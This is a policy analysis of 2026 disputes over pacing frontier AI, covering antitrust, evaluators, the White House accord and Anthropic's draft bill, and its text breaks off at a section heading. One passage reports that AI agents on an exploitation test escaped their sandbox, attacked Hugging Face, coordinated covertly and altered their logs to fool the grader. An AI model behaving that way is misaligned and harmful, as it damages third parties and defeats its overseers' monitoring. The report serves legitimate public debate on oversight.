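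As precedents it cited the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and the Basel III rules for banks. Both had force without a treaty, because countries that ignored the task force risked a blacklist and national regulators enforced Basel III. But a small group of mostly rich states wrote the task force's standards, and other countries had to follow them or pay more to do business abroad. An AI body led by the United States could put excluded countries in the same position, even if the G7 made it public and enforceable.

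### The open-weights letter

In late July Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, published an open letter in favour of open-weight models. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and the data company Palantir were among the first 25 signatories. Cohere joined on Saturday 25 July, when the list had more than 50 signatories, and was the only company to sign with headquarters in Canada. OpenAI and Google also signed. Anthropic was the one major exception, according to McLauchlan (2026), in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*.

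The letter argues that such models would make the American AI economy more competitive and easier to enter. It also warns against the "misappropriation" of American models, including by distillation, and calls for targeted legal and commercial measures against it instead of restrictions on open models. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, gave a different reason for signing, writing that the people who use the technology need to control it, or else it becomes another means of "tech oligarchy control". The letter came from the world's leading seller of AI chips, and its other signatories include several of the companies that people usually mean by that phrase.

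The signatories' interests overlap but differ. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it gains when many companies run their own. Cohere needs customers to trust that they can keep a model whatever happens to its supplier, and it had released its most powerful model, Command A+, with open weights. OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed, and signing did not oblige them to publish anything. They would also benefit from measures against distillation, which protect closed models from imitators. Anthropic earns money from models that only it and its cloud partners can run, and it considers the theft of weights a serious danger.

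On this question a company's position depends more on what it sells than on how large it is. A rule against publishing the weights of powerful models would hurt Cohere and Mistral, but Nvidia and Meta would fight it alongside them. Alliances also shift from one question to the next. Microsoft signed the letter with Cohere less than two weeks after Nadella endorsed Hassabis's standards body, which would test both open and closed models and could keep either kind off the American market. Google also signed the letter, although Hassabis had warned Axios that within 18 months open models could have dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities that no government could control.

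## September 2026: Cohere, Mistral and others reject the call to slow down

Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter. Seven weeks after it appeared, on 12 September 2026, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that all AI companies must improve their models more slowly, though progress would "still seem fast". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. The next day Aidan Gomez of Cohere called the plan a cartel.

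### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei gave two reasons. Since about the summer, he wrote, AI had been improving much faster, mainly because it now helps build the next generation of AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. He said this was starting across the industry, including at Anthropic, and could exceed people's ability to understand and control the results.

His other reason was an incident at OpenAI in July, when the company was testing models on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents, most of them running an unreleased research model, escaped their closed test environment. Hundreds then attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the American law firm Holland & Knight.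 The American Conservative adds that the agents believed some of the test's answers were on Hugging Face, and that they altered their own activity logs to fool the program grading them.

The damage was small, but Amodei worries that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months through a network of hijacked computers. The incident is good evidence that agents can work together against their instructions, but much weaker evidence about how soon they could do so on that scale.

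Amodei saw little sense in the pause others proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

### Evaluators, coordination and a treaty

Anthropic immediately adopted one part of the plan, embedded evaluators. They would have desks, badges, company laptops and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, and would check both the company's training process and its finished models. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that they could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Amodei wants governments to require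 other frontier companies to do the same.

Amodei also wants frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits on how fast they progress. Holland & Knight describe how this might work. If a model passed a checkpoint, such as breaking into software by itself at a certain success rate, its developer would have to show that the model was safe in specified ways before developing it further or releasing it. Companies might also limit the computation they use, the way they structure training, or their use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver.

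Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China. Amodei would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might later seek a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He compared this limit to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

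Infobae points out that Anthropic's only unilateral commitment was to let others monitor it. Any slowdown depended on competitors, the US government or the Chinese government. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed that none of the companies that backed the plan named a model it would delay. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models earlier that month.

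### What the plan means for companies behind the frontier

Amodei addressed his plan to "frontier AI companies" and asked nothing of the companies trailing them. He called regulation of "all US frontier AI companies" the most effective method of pacing, since it would also bind those unwilling to cooperate. A law limited to American companies would slow the strongest competitors of Cohere and Mistral without restricting either company. The agreement among companies in democracies is a greater concern for them because a voluntary agreement has no legal threshold, so its members could decide whom to invite and what to ask of those who join later.

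The American Conservative notes that Amodei does not mention open-weight models, which the magazine considers perhaps the greatest long-term competitive threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. The omission leaves open how such models would be evaluated, which matters to Mistral and Cohere. Evaluators could inspect an open-weight model during training as easily as a closed one, but a check before release would have to be stricter because the developer can't withdraw the model afterward.

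Whether checkpoints protect the leaders depends on how long each company waits at them. Suppose a leader reaches a checkpoint today and a smaller developer reaches the same one in 12 months:

| Wait at the checkpoint | Leader passes | Smaller developer passes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | now | month 12 | 12 months |
| Six months for each | month 6 | month 18 | 12 months |
| Six months for the leader, two for the follower, which reuses tests that already exist | month 6 | month 14 | 8 months |
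| Six months for the leader, ten for the follower, which has to wait for an evaluator | month 6 | month 22 | 16 months |

If all developers wait equally long, the gap between them stays the same. The leaders could narrow it by publishing the tests and safeguards that allowed them to proceed, or widen it by sharing these only with one another. An agreement among competitors that covers safety methods should therefore require members to publish them wherever doing so wouldn't help attackers. Amodei wrote that pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant only that no company would lose out to a less careful one, but a company trying to catch up could reasonably read this as a promise that the leaders will stay ahead.

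### Gomez's argument

Cohere published Gomez's reply on 13 September under the title "Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?". He accepts the need for guardrails and expects AI to change medicine, power grids and national security within a generation. But he argues that a few dominant companies are asking to set safety standards for the whole world and to decide how fast the technology advances. He says they want competition law relaxed so they can do this, and are using fear as a pretext. He calls this a cartel and cites two cases in which, he says, governments gave private firms similar privileges with very bad results.

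The claim that the companies would "dictate the terms for everyone else" is partly right. Amodei prefers regulation, and in a follow-up essay he listed five elements that legislation should contain, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* describes as a minimum. But Amodei also wrote in September that laws take time and that companies should voluntarily set joint standards in the meantime. Those standards would probably become the starting point for the law, much as the largest developers' safety frameworks became the model for the Seoul commitments and then for the EU code of practice.

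The agreement can fairly be called a cartel in form, because competitors would jointly restrict what they produce. They could profit from this even if there were no smaller developers, since each could spend less on its next model without fear that the others would overtake it. Ordinary cartels exist only for such profits, but this one might also prevent a disaster. Its resemblance to a cartel is therefore a reason for caution, but doesn't settle whether the agreement is worth having.

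Gomez offers little evidence that the fear is a pretext. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accuses Amodei of favouring only rules that benefit Anthropic, but still accepts that Amodei believes what he writes. Karpf objects that Amodei is not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

Gomez instead wants what he calls "evidenced standards", written with wide participation. Combined with his Toronto remarks and Cohere's 2023 Senate paper, his proposal amounts to public standards, with duties scaled to a company's size and, eventually, formal tests by regulators. This approach would give smaller developers a fairer hearing than a private agreement.

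The alternative has two weaknesses. The companies that train the most capable models hold much of the evidence about them, so a public body would need people with roughly the access that Amodei offers his evaluators to write evidence-based standards. The process would also be slow. The EU code of practice took ten months to write, and the law behind it had taken more than three years. If Amodei is right about the next six to 12 months, such standards would arrive too late, although Gomez could answer that a deadline set by one interested party is a poor reason to skip the process.

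Cohere's leaders also doubt part of the danger. Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026) reports that Frosst, one of the company's founders, does not expect artificial general intelligence, a machine that thinks like a person. That same week, Gomez challenged predictions of doom at the ALL IN conference, according to Kervin's *AI companies need to show their work* (2026). People who expect AI to remain a business tool have much less reason to accept a temporary cartel than people who expect it to start improving itself beyond human control. The disagreement over who should write the rules is therefore partly about how soon that might happen.

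### The credit-rating agencies

Gomez's first precedent is from 1975. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, was revising its rules on how much capital brokers must hold against the bonds they own. It needed a measure of how safe each bond was, so it recognised the ratings of three firms, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. The SEC never published formal criteria for other firms to qualify, and the three firms earned most of their income from the issuers whose bonds they rated.

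Gomez writes that 25 years later there were still only three. That was true in 2000, but the SEC had recognised four more firms in between, and mergers had absorbed them all. He is also broadly right about what followed. The agencies gave their highest rating to thousands of securities built from risky mortgages. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. The agencies share the blame for the crisis with the banks that created and traded these securities and the regulators who let the banks borrow so much.

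The comparison works well for Amodei's evaluators. A company that pays its evaluator can replace a strict one with a lenient one, and official approval discourages everyone else from checking. Few organisations can currently do these evaluations. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast episode on the September dispute, describes a "monopoly on trust" held by METR, the non-profit that Amodei gives as his example. METR takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative points out that one of METR's funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela.

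Karpf prefers a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001. He asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn far less than the Anthropic employees at the next desk, he argues, many will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Andersen earned more from advising Enron than from auditing it. A similar conflict arose when Anthropic later hired Accenture as an evaluator, because the two companies had formed a joint business group in December 2025 to bring Claude to corporate customers.

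The comparison fits the cartel charge less well. The rating agencies correspond to METR and Accenture, not to OpenAI and Anthropic. The agencies' privileged position kept out rival agencies, but it did not give large banks the right to agree among themselves which bonds to issue or how quickly.

The history after 1975 also suggests that open entry is not enough. In 2006 Congress required the SEC to adopt a public registration process, and about ten firms are now registered, but the original three still issue more than 90% of ratings. More competition may even have made ratings worse. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as Fitch took business from the two larger agencies, those agencies' ratings became more generous and less informative. This is what one would expect when customers can choose who rates them.

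In 2010 the US Senate voted for a different remedy, a public board that would assign a credit rating agency to each complex security, but Congress replaced it with a study in the final law. For AI, a public body could assign evaluators and pay them from a fund that all covered developers pay into. Anthropic had already suggested a common fund in its June framework. Assignment would also prevent OpenAI and Anthropic from booking all the good evaluators, which would help a company like Mistral.

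### The car makers' exemption

EU law forbids agreements that restrict competition, but lets the European Commission exempt categories of agreement whose benefits outweigh the harm. An exemption for the sale and servicing of cars took effect in 1985. Gomez recounts that manufacturers argued they had to control who was qualified to sell and repair cars because cars were complex and safety-critical. The exemption let a manufacturer give each dealer a territory, forbid dealers to supply independent resellers, and discourage them from selling other makes.

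In 2000 Britain's Competition Commission concluded that British private customers were paying about 10% too much for new cars, and blamed the distribution system. Some manufacturers went beyond what the exemption allowed. In 1998 the European Commission fined Volkswagen for stopping its Italian dealers from selling to German and Austrian customers. The European Commission renewed the system once, in 1995, and replaced it in 2002 with rules that gave independent garages and multi-brand dealers more freedom.

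Gomez is right that an industry used a safety argument to get control over who could enter a market, and that the resulting exemption lasted 17 years. A waiver for AI companies would need an early end date and shouldn't let them decide who is qualified to test, adapt or install a model. But the 1985 exemption covered agreements between each manufacturer and its own dealers. Volkswagen and Renault still had to compete with each other, and the exemption didn't allow them to agree on how fast to develop new engines. Amodei is asking for permission for competing AI companies to make that kind of agreement.

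Gomez could have chosen a closer case from the same industry. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had colluded on systems for cleaning diesel exhaust. The companies had met legally to discuss technical questions, but then agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The case is a serious warning for AI because companies that meet to discuss safety could also agree on a comfortable minimum. It also suggests that any waiver should let companies agree to limit dangerous abilities but never to limit their safety work.

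### The dispute over competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts may treat a pact to slow development as an agreement to restrict output. If a court considers the pact a "naked" restriction with no other purpose, it is automatically illegal, and a good motive is unlikely to change that. If the pact is part of a legitimate collaboration, the court weighs its benefits against its harms.

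The US Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument in 1978. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, claiming that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the Court ruled that this could not justify suppressing competition itself. The law firm Holland & Knight therefore distinguishes a promise to "collectively slow capability development" from a joint investment in safety research in which each company sets its own schedule. An existing law on cooperative research partly protects the joint investment.

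Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that by 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an agreement to slow AI. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's acknowledgement that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. The case looks difficult to win on those statements alone, because endorsing an essay is not the same as agreeing to do what it proposes, and no company had announced a delay.

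Gomez told the Toronto summit that the request for looser antitrust rules should raise red flags, according to Karadeglia and Lord. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that in Washington, lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies also asked whether even a narrow waiver would strengthen the largest firms. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse" and proposed their own structure for safety talks. Vice-President JD Vance, who had raised the same suspicion about incumbents at the Paris summit, said that companies begging for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

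Clearer guidance is one alternative to an antitrust waiver. The Mercatus Center, an American research centre that favours free markets, has urged the antitrust agencies to publish guidance on which collaborations between AI companies are acceptable, so that useful ones can go ahead and companies can't pass off cartels as collaboration. Guidance would be enough for sharing test methods or warnings about incidents, but probably not for agreed limits on the pace of development.

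The United States already has a model for those limits in the Defense Production Act. The Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors. Officials attend the meetings, the antitrust authorities review the agreement, and it expires unless the government renews it. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. A similar arrangement for AI would answer much of Gomez's complaint if it also admitted any developer, including foreign ones, that met published criteria. By early October the White House had taken a less formal route. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #188*, technology leaders signed a "morally binding" accord at the White House that gave the labs permission to meet and agree on safety standards.

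An American waiver would not protect the companies in Europe, because EU competition law covers agreements that affect the European market wherever the parties come from. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021), a law review article, examined cooperation on AI safety under these rules. Companies can claim an exemption under Article 101(3) of the EU treaty if their agreement promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only necessary restrictions and leaves real competition. A pact to slow progress is a poor fit for the first condition unless the Commission accepts that safer technology is progress. Mistral, Cohere and Black Forest Labs could all be complainants in a case against the pact. Europe's smaller developers therefore have more power over the agreement than Gomez's essay suggests.

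### Other critics, other objections

Mistral responded to the September call by accusing the incumbents of consolidating their position. In Delhi in February, Arthur Mensch had raised the same concern about concentration and dismissed extreme risks as science fiction. His company therefore disagrees with Amodei more fundamentally than Gomez does.

Black Forest Labs objected to arbitrary thresholds. Computation is a crude measure of danger, especially for a company whose models make pictures and video, and the EU's experience shows how quickly a threshold can come to cover companies lawmakers did not have in mind. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, which would make any threshold based on it partly arbitrary. But this is a reason to review the threshold often or add other tests, as Anthropic's June framework does with its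 revenue and spending conditions.

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, supported evaluators but not a slowdown. His view carries some weight because OpenAI's agents had attacked his company. It is also the easiest position to put into practice, because a company can admit evaluators without an agreement with its competitors and so needs no waiver. However, an evaluator who finds a serious fault can report it but can't give anyone more time to repair it. Delangue also has a commercial reason to oppose delay, since Hugging Face depends on a steady supply of new models, most of them open.

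A German industry association considered the whole debate irrelevant to companies that are still catching up. This is largely true of limits on pace, which would bind the leaders first, but less true of safety standards, which will eventually apply to any company that does catch up. The danger is also relevant to these companies, since a swarm of agents from California could take over the computers of even a Stuttgart firm with no AI model of its own.

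Very rich companies that are behind the leading labs have also used the argument about entrenchment. In August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called President Trump and stopped a proposed self-regulatory body for AI by arguing that it would entrench the top three labs, according to The New Indian Express. Musk endorsed Amodei's essay a few weeks later. He may have changed his mind after the Hugging Face incident, or he may have seen little risk in endorsing a plan that specified no actual limit.

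China's foreign ministry called the proposal "fearmongering" from a Cold War playbook, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The state-run Global Times accused the United States of seeking "regulatory monopolies", a phrase Alberto Romero quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### The case against the critics

The duties that Amodei proposes would fall on very few companies, a point he has long insisted on. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted his repeated calls to reduce the hurdles for young companies that do not work at the frontier. The figures in Anthropic's June framework support him for now, since they probably exempted Cohere, Mistral and Black Forest Labs when the company published them. His September essay mentions the accusation of regulatory capture only in passing, as a disadvantage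 to Anthropic of supporting regulation. A better answer than his record would be a clause in any agreement that exempted trailing companies from its limits until they reached the leaders' present abilities. Anthropic would lose little by accepting such a clause if he means what he says.

Amodei also has a good argument that a company can't slow down for long by itself. If Anthropic stopped for a year, its customers could move to OpenAI, and the most capable models would then come from a company that had not stopped, so the public would be little safer. Gomez does not explain how a single developer should deal with this problem, and the public standards he prefers would take time to establish.

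But the argument doesn't excuse the companies from short pauses, since they have already made several. After the July incident, OpenAI paused a major part of its training and its work on the next Astra model, and Anthropic stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. Near the end of September, OpenAI also withdrew a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed alignment tests. None of these steps required a waiver. Companies can evidently bear a delay of weeks or months, so competition is a real obstacle only to the delay of a year or two that Amodei wants.

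The evidence of danger does not depend on Anthropic drawing attention to it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and METR investigated the attack. Anthropic also admitted to similar but less serious incidents, which Infobae reports were partly caused by its failure to filter out broken training environments. It had little to gain from volunteering this when it was about to sell shares. Gomez himself says that AI is lowering the cost of cyberattacks faster than defences are improving, one of the dangers Amodei describes.

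David Sacks answers that companies already pay through the courts when their models cause harm, but this covers only part of the problem. The New Indian Express points out that the agents attacked third parties, not OpenAI's customers, so customers leaving an unreliable supplier would not have prevented the attacks. A lawsuit comes after the damage, and a company might be unable to pay for a catastrophe, so some kind of rule in advance seems necessary.

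The critics have their own interest in AI development continuing quickly. The day after the G7 lunch at Evian in June, Gomez told Agence France-Presse that nobody was going to pause, that the idea was "stupid" and unrealistic, and that Canada and Europe should accelerate (Boursorama, *IA : le patron de Cohere alerte sur la dépendance technologique de l’Europe*). He wanted democracies to work together to produce several AI champions, since not every country can afford its own. Cohere would obviously be one of them, and the few companies that governments chose would also have privileges that others lack.

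Gomez's commercial interest is less clear than this suggests, because a slowdown that bound only the leaders would help Cohere, which could keep improving while OpenAI and Anthropic waited. If he were thinking only of Cohere's position, he might have welcomed such a plan and asked for a written exemption. His opposition makes more sense if he expects the limits to reach Cohere, or expects the leaders to use their meetings to agree on more than the pace of development.

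But followers have less to learn from when leaders slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader, because they copy methods that American companies have already proved and learn from American models' answers. It estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. Cohere and Mistral can also use methods that others have tested at great expense, though not necessarily to the same degree. If a leader stops publishing or holds its models back for half a year, the two companies can learn less from it, so a slowdown would narrow their gap by less than the length of the delay.

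## October to December 2026: what governments and companies did next

On 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and six executives from the largest developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a much weaker agreement than Amodei had asked for. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new official name for AI. The six were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, which quotes much of the accord.

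### What the accord commits companies to

Each signatory promises four layers of control. The first is the company's own monitoring, which should notice and stop a model in training that starts breaking into another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The second is a separate internal team that checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes what went wrong. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the safeguards. The fourth is a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

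The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* found that it lacked detail. The accord's text says "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

All six signatories run American companies. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names executives who attended without signing, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, and they also run American companies. Neither that report nor IANS mentions any consultation with developers abroad. In 2023 the White House had at least included the Canadian developer Cohere in a second round of voluntary commitments, within two months of the first.

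None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company develops its models, so it isn't the cartel that Gomez had described two weeks earlier. It makes every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely", which leaves each one free to keep its own schedule. That avoids the main antitrust problem with a joint slowdown. The accord contains no antitrust waiver, and a president can't suspend the Sherman Act by signing a pledge.

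Smaller developers have more reason to worry about the regular meetings. Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. If Congress later turns those standards into law, six American companies will have written the first draft, and one of them sells the chips Cohere and Mistral use to train their models. The four layers also require a minimum number of people, however few customers a company has, because the second layer needs different people from the first and the fourth needs independent directors. Mistral, whose whole compliance team has five people, could manage this, but a start-up with 30 employees would find it much harder.

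Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he didn't name any members or explain how it would work. The proposal fell well short of the standards body that Hassabis had hoped would be running by the end of the year.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had privately shared with a few congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could stop a model only if it posed an imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Anthropic's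 June framework had listed going to court as one option among several.

Developers would also have to write safety frameworks, publish a report on each new model, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. A company could still switch to a more lenient evaluator, as bond issuers could with rating agencies.

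Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. David Sacks thought some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but objected that its compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 24/7 Wall St., 2026).

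A critic quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion article, objected that today's leading models take about 10^27 FLOP to train, a hundred times Anthropic's threshold of 10^25, while the Californian and New York laws use 10^26. This is a good point, and it matters more to Mistral than to most of Silicon Valley. Mistral Large 2 probably took slightly more than 10^25 FLOP, which would put Mistral above Anthropic's threshold but below California's. But the financial test in Anthropic's June framework, if Congress kept it, would still exempt start-ups with little money.

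*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft. Cimino said the damage threshold came from Californian law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. He also said Amodei's ideas on pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy language. Mowshowitz replied that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it in court afterwards, since some mistakes with AI can't be undone.

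The draft is useful evidence because Anthropic did not write it for the public. It suggests that Anthropic was trying to protect itself from its own government, which had cut off its newest models in June, more than to burden its competitors. A blocking power that the government can hardly use would protect Mistral's models as much as Anthropic's. The 10^25 threshold is the exception, and raising it to 10^26 would probably help Mistral more than any other single change. However, regulators would then learn less about models between the two thresholds, and those models get better as training methods improve.

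### The five principles of November

On 30 November, six weeks after the leak, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a much stricter law.

| | Draft bill, October | Essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | Imminent danger above $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or severe injuries | Unacceptable risk, or abilities that have outgrown the safeguards |
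| Who decides | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A government agency, through a defined procedure |
| State laws | Overrides some of them | States can go further in most areas |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | None | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first |

The law would cover companies that develop AI at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Whether that includes Mistral and Cohere depends largely on how "near" is defined. Amodei denies any intention to hamper smaller companies and writes that the regulation Anthropic supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies", so some of it may apply to other companies too.

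He had made the same defence in August. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies while "advantaging" smaller competitors. In the same post, which The Code has archived, he said that California's SB 53 completely exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. That slightly overstates the exemption, because a smaller developer with a model above 10^26 FLOP must still publish a basic report and disclose critical incidents. He added that the government tests Anthropic favours would be more rigorous for frontier models than for those behind them. Such a rule would help Cohere far more than a general assurance about intentions.

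Amodei's first principle would require a company to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it, and to disclose serious incidents. A developer that follows the EU code of practice already does much of this work, so the extra cost for Mistral would be small if regulators accepted the same documents. A company that sells only outside Europe would have to start from scratch.

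**Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. They would also test the company's security by trying to steal the model's weights. The government could block internal training as well as release. This partly answers Gomez, who wanted public authorities in charge. Licensing could still reproduce the problem he described in credit ratings if the government approved only three or four testers. Free testing by a government laboratory would remove most of the disadvantage that testing creates for smaller developers.

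**Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit evaluators with access like an employee's. These evaluators could now come directly from the government, which answers the objection that a bank examiner works for the supervisor and not for the bank. If a law required ten evaluators at $400,000 a year each and made the company pay for them, the $4 million cost would be 1% of Mistral's annualised sales in February and about 4% of Black Forest Labs' estimated revenue.

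A waiting period would apply to any frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones. The model could not help improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and the agency could extend this. People would use the time to study the model. Safety work would probably be exempt. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

The effect on followers depends on what "more capable" means. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version that applies only to models that advance the frontier. If a law used that definition, Mistral would not have to wait while it was behind the frontier. If the law compared each model with the same company's previous one, Mistral would wait as long as OpenAI. A 90-day wait is substantial compared with the leaders' advantage. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate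 that American frontier companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. But the gap would not shrink by the full 90 days, since the leader could keep working with its older models.

If Anthropic sold a new model during the waiting period, a competitor could use it to write training code before Anthropic's own researchers were allowed to. To prevent this, either the ban would have to cover customers who build AI, which would affect Cohere and Mistral, or Anthropic would have to delay the sale.

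Under the pacing principle, an agency would set levels of ability and the safeguards each level requires, and could block the training or deployment of any model that lacked them. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computation and suggests CAISI as the agency. As with Amodei's earlier checkpoints, companies behind the leaders would benefit if the leaders published their safeguards. This principle does the most to address the September complaint that companies would set the pace for everyone else. But the agency would be American, and CAISI had difficulty keeping a director this year.

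A law based on the five principles would need no antitrust waiver, because none of them requires competitors to agree among themselves and each company would obey the regulator separately. Gomez's cartel charge therefore would not apply to the legislative plan, though it would still apply to any voluntary agreement made before the law.

Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, which could leave a company with several sets of rules to follow. Technology groups say this burden is already excessive, and it is heaviest for small companies with few lawyers. In a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei also insists that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes. A company trying to capture a regulator would normally strongly want that protection, so his refusal of it is some evidence that he is not trying to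 do this.

### A delay, and the reaction to it

Alongside the essay, Anthropic moved the main training run of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. It also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Dozens of technical employees have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to follow, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

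In September nobody who endorsed the slowdown had named a model they would delay, but Anthropic has since named one. One sceptic quoted by Hot Air suspected that the company had missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as restraint. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, although the embedded evaluators might be able to. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, which supports Amodei's argument that one company's restraint does little to slow the industry.

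Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, raised an objection similar to those of Cohere and Black Forest Labs. He argued that rules for laboratories that can afford large legal teams would let the incumbents write the rules and keep others out. He also complained that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. Exempting start-ups answers the first complaint only until they outgrow the exemption. The second complaint applies equally to the public regulators that Gomez would prefer.

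Others thought Amodei had asked for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. A ban would be better commercially for companies behind the leaders than a waiting period, because the leaders would have to stop at the limit while Mistral and Cohere caught up. Senate Majority Leader John Thune has also worked on a draft with Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. At the end of November, these bills and the FRONTIER Act were still proposals.

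### Europe's choice: build models or build on them

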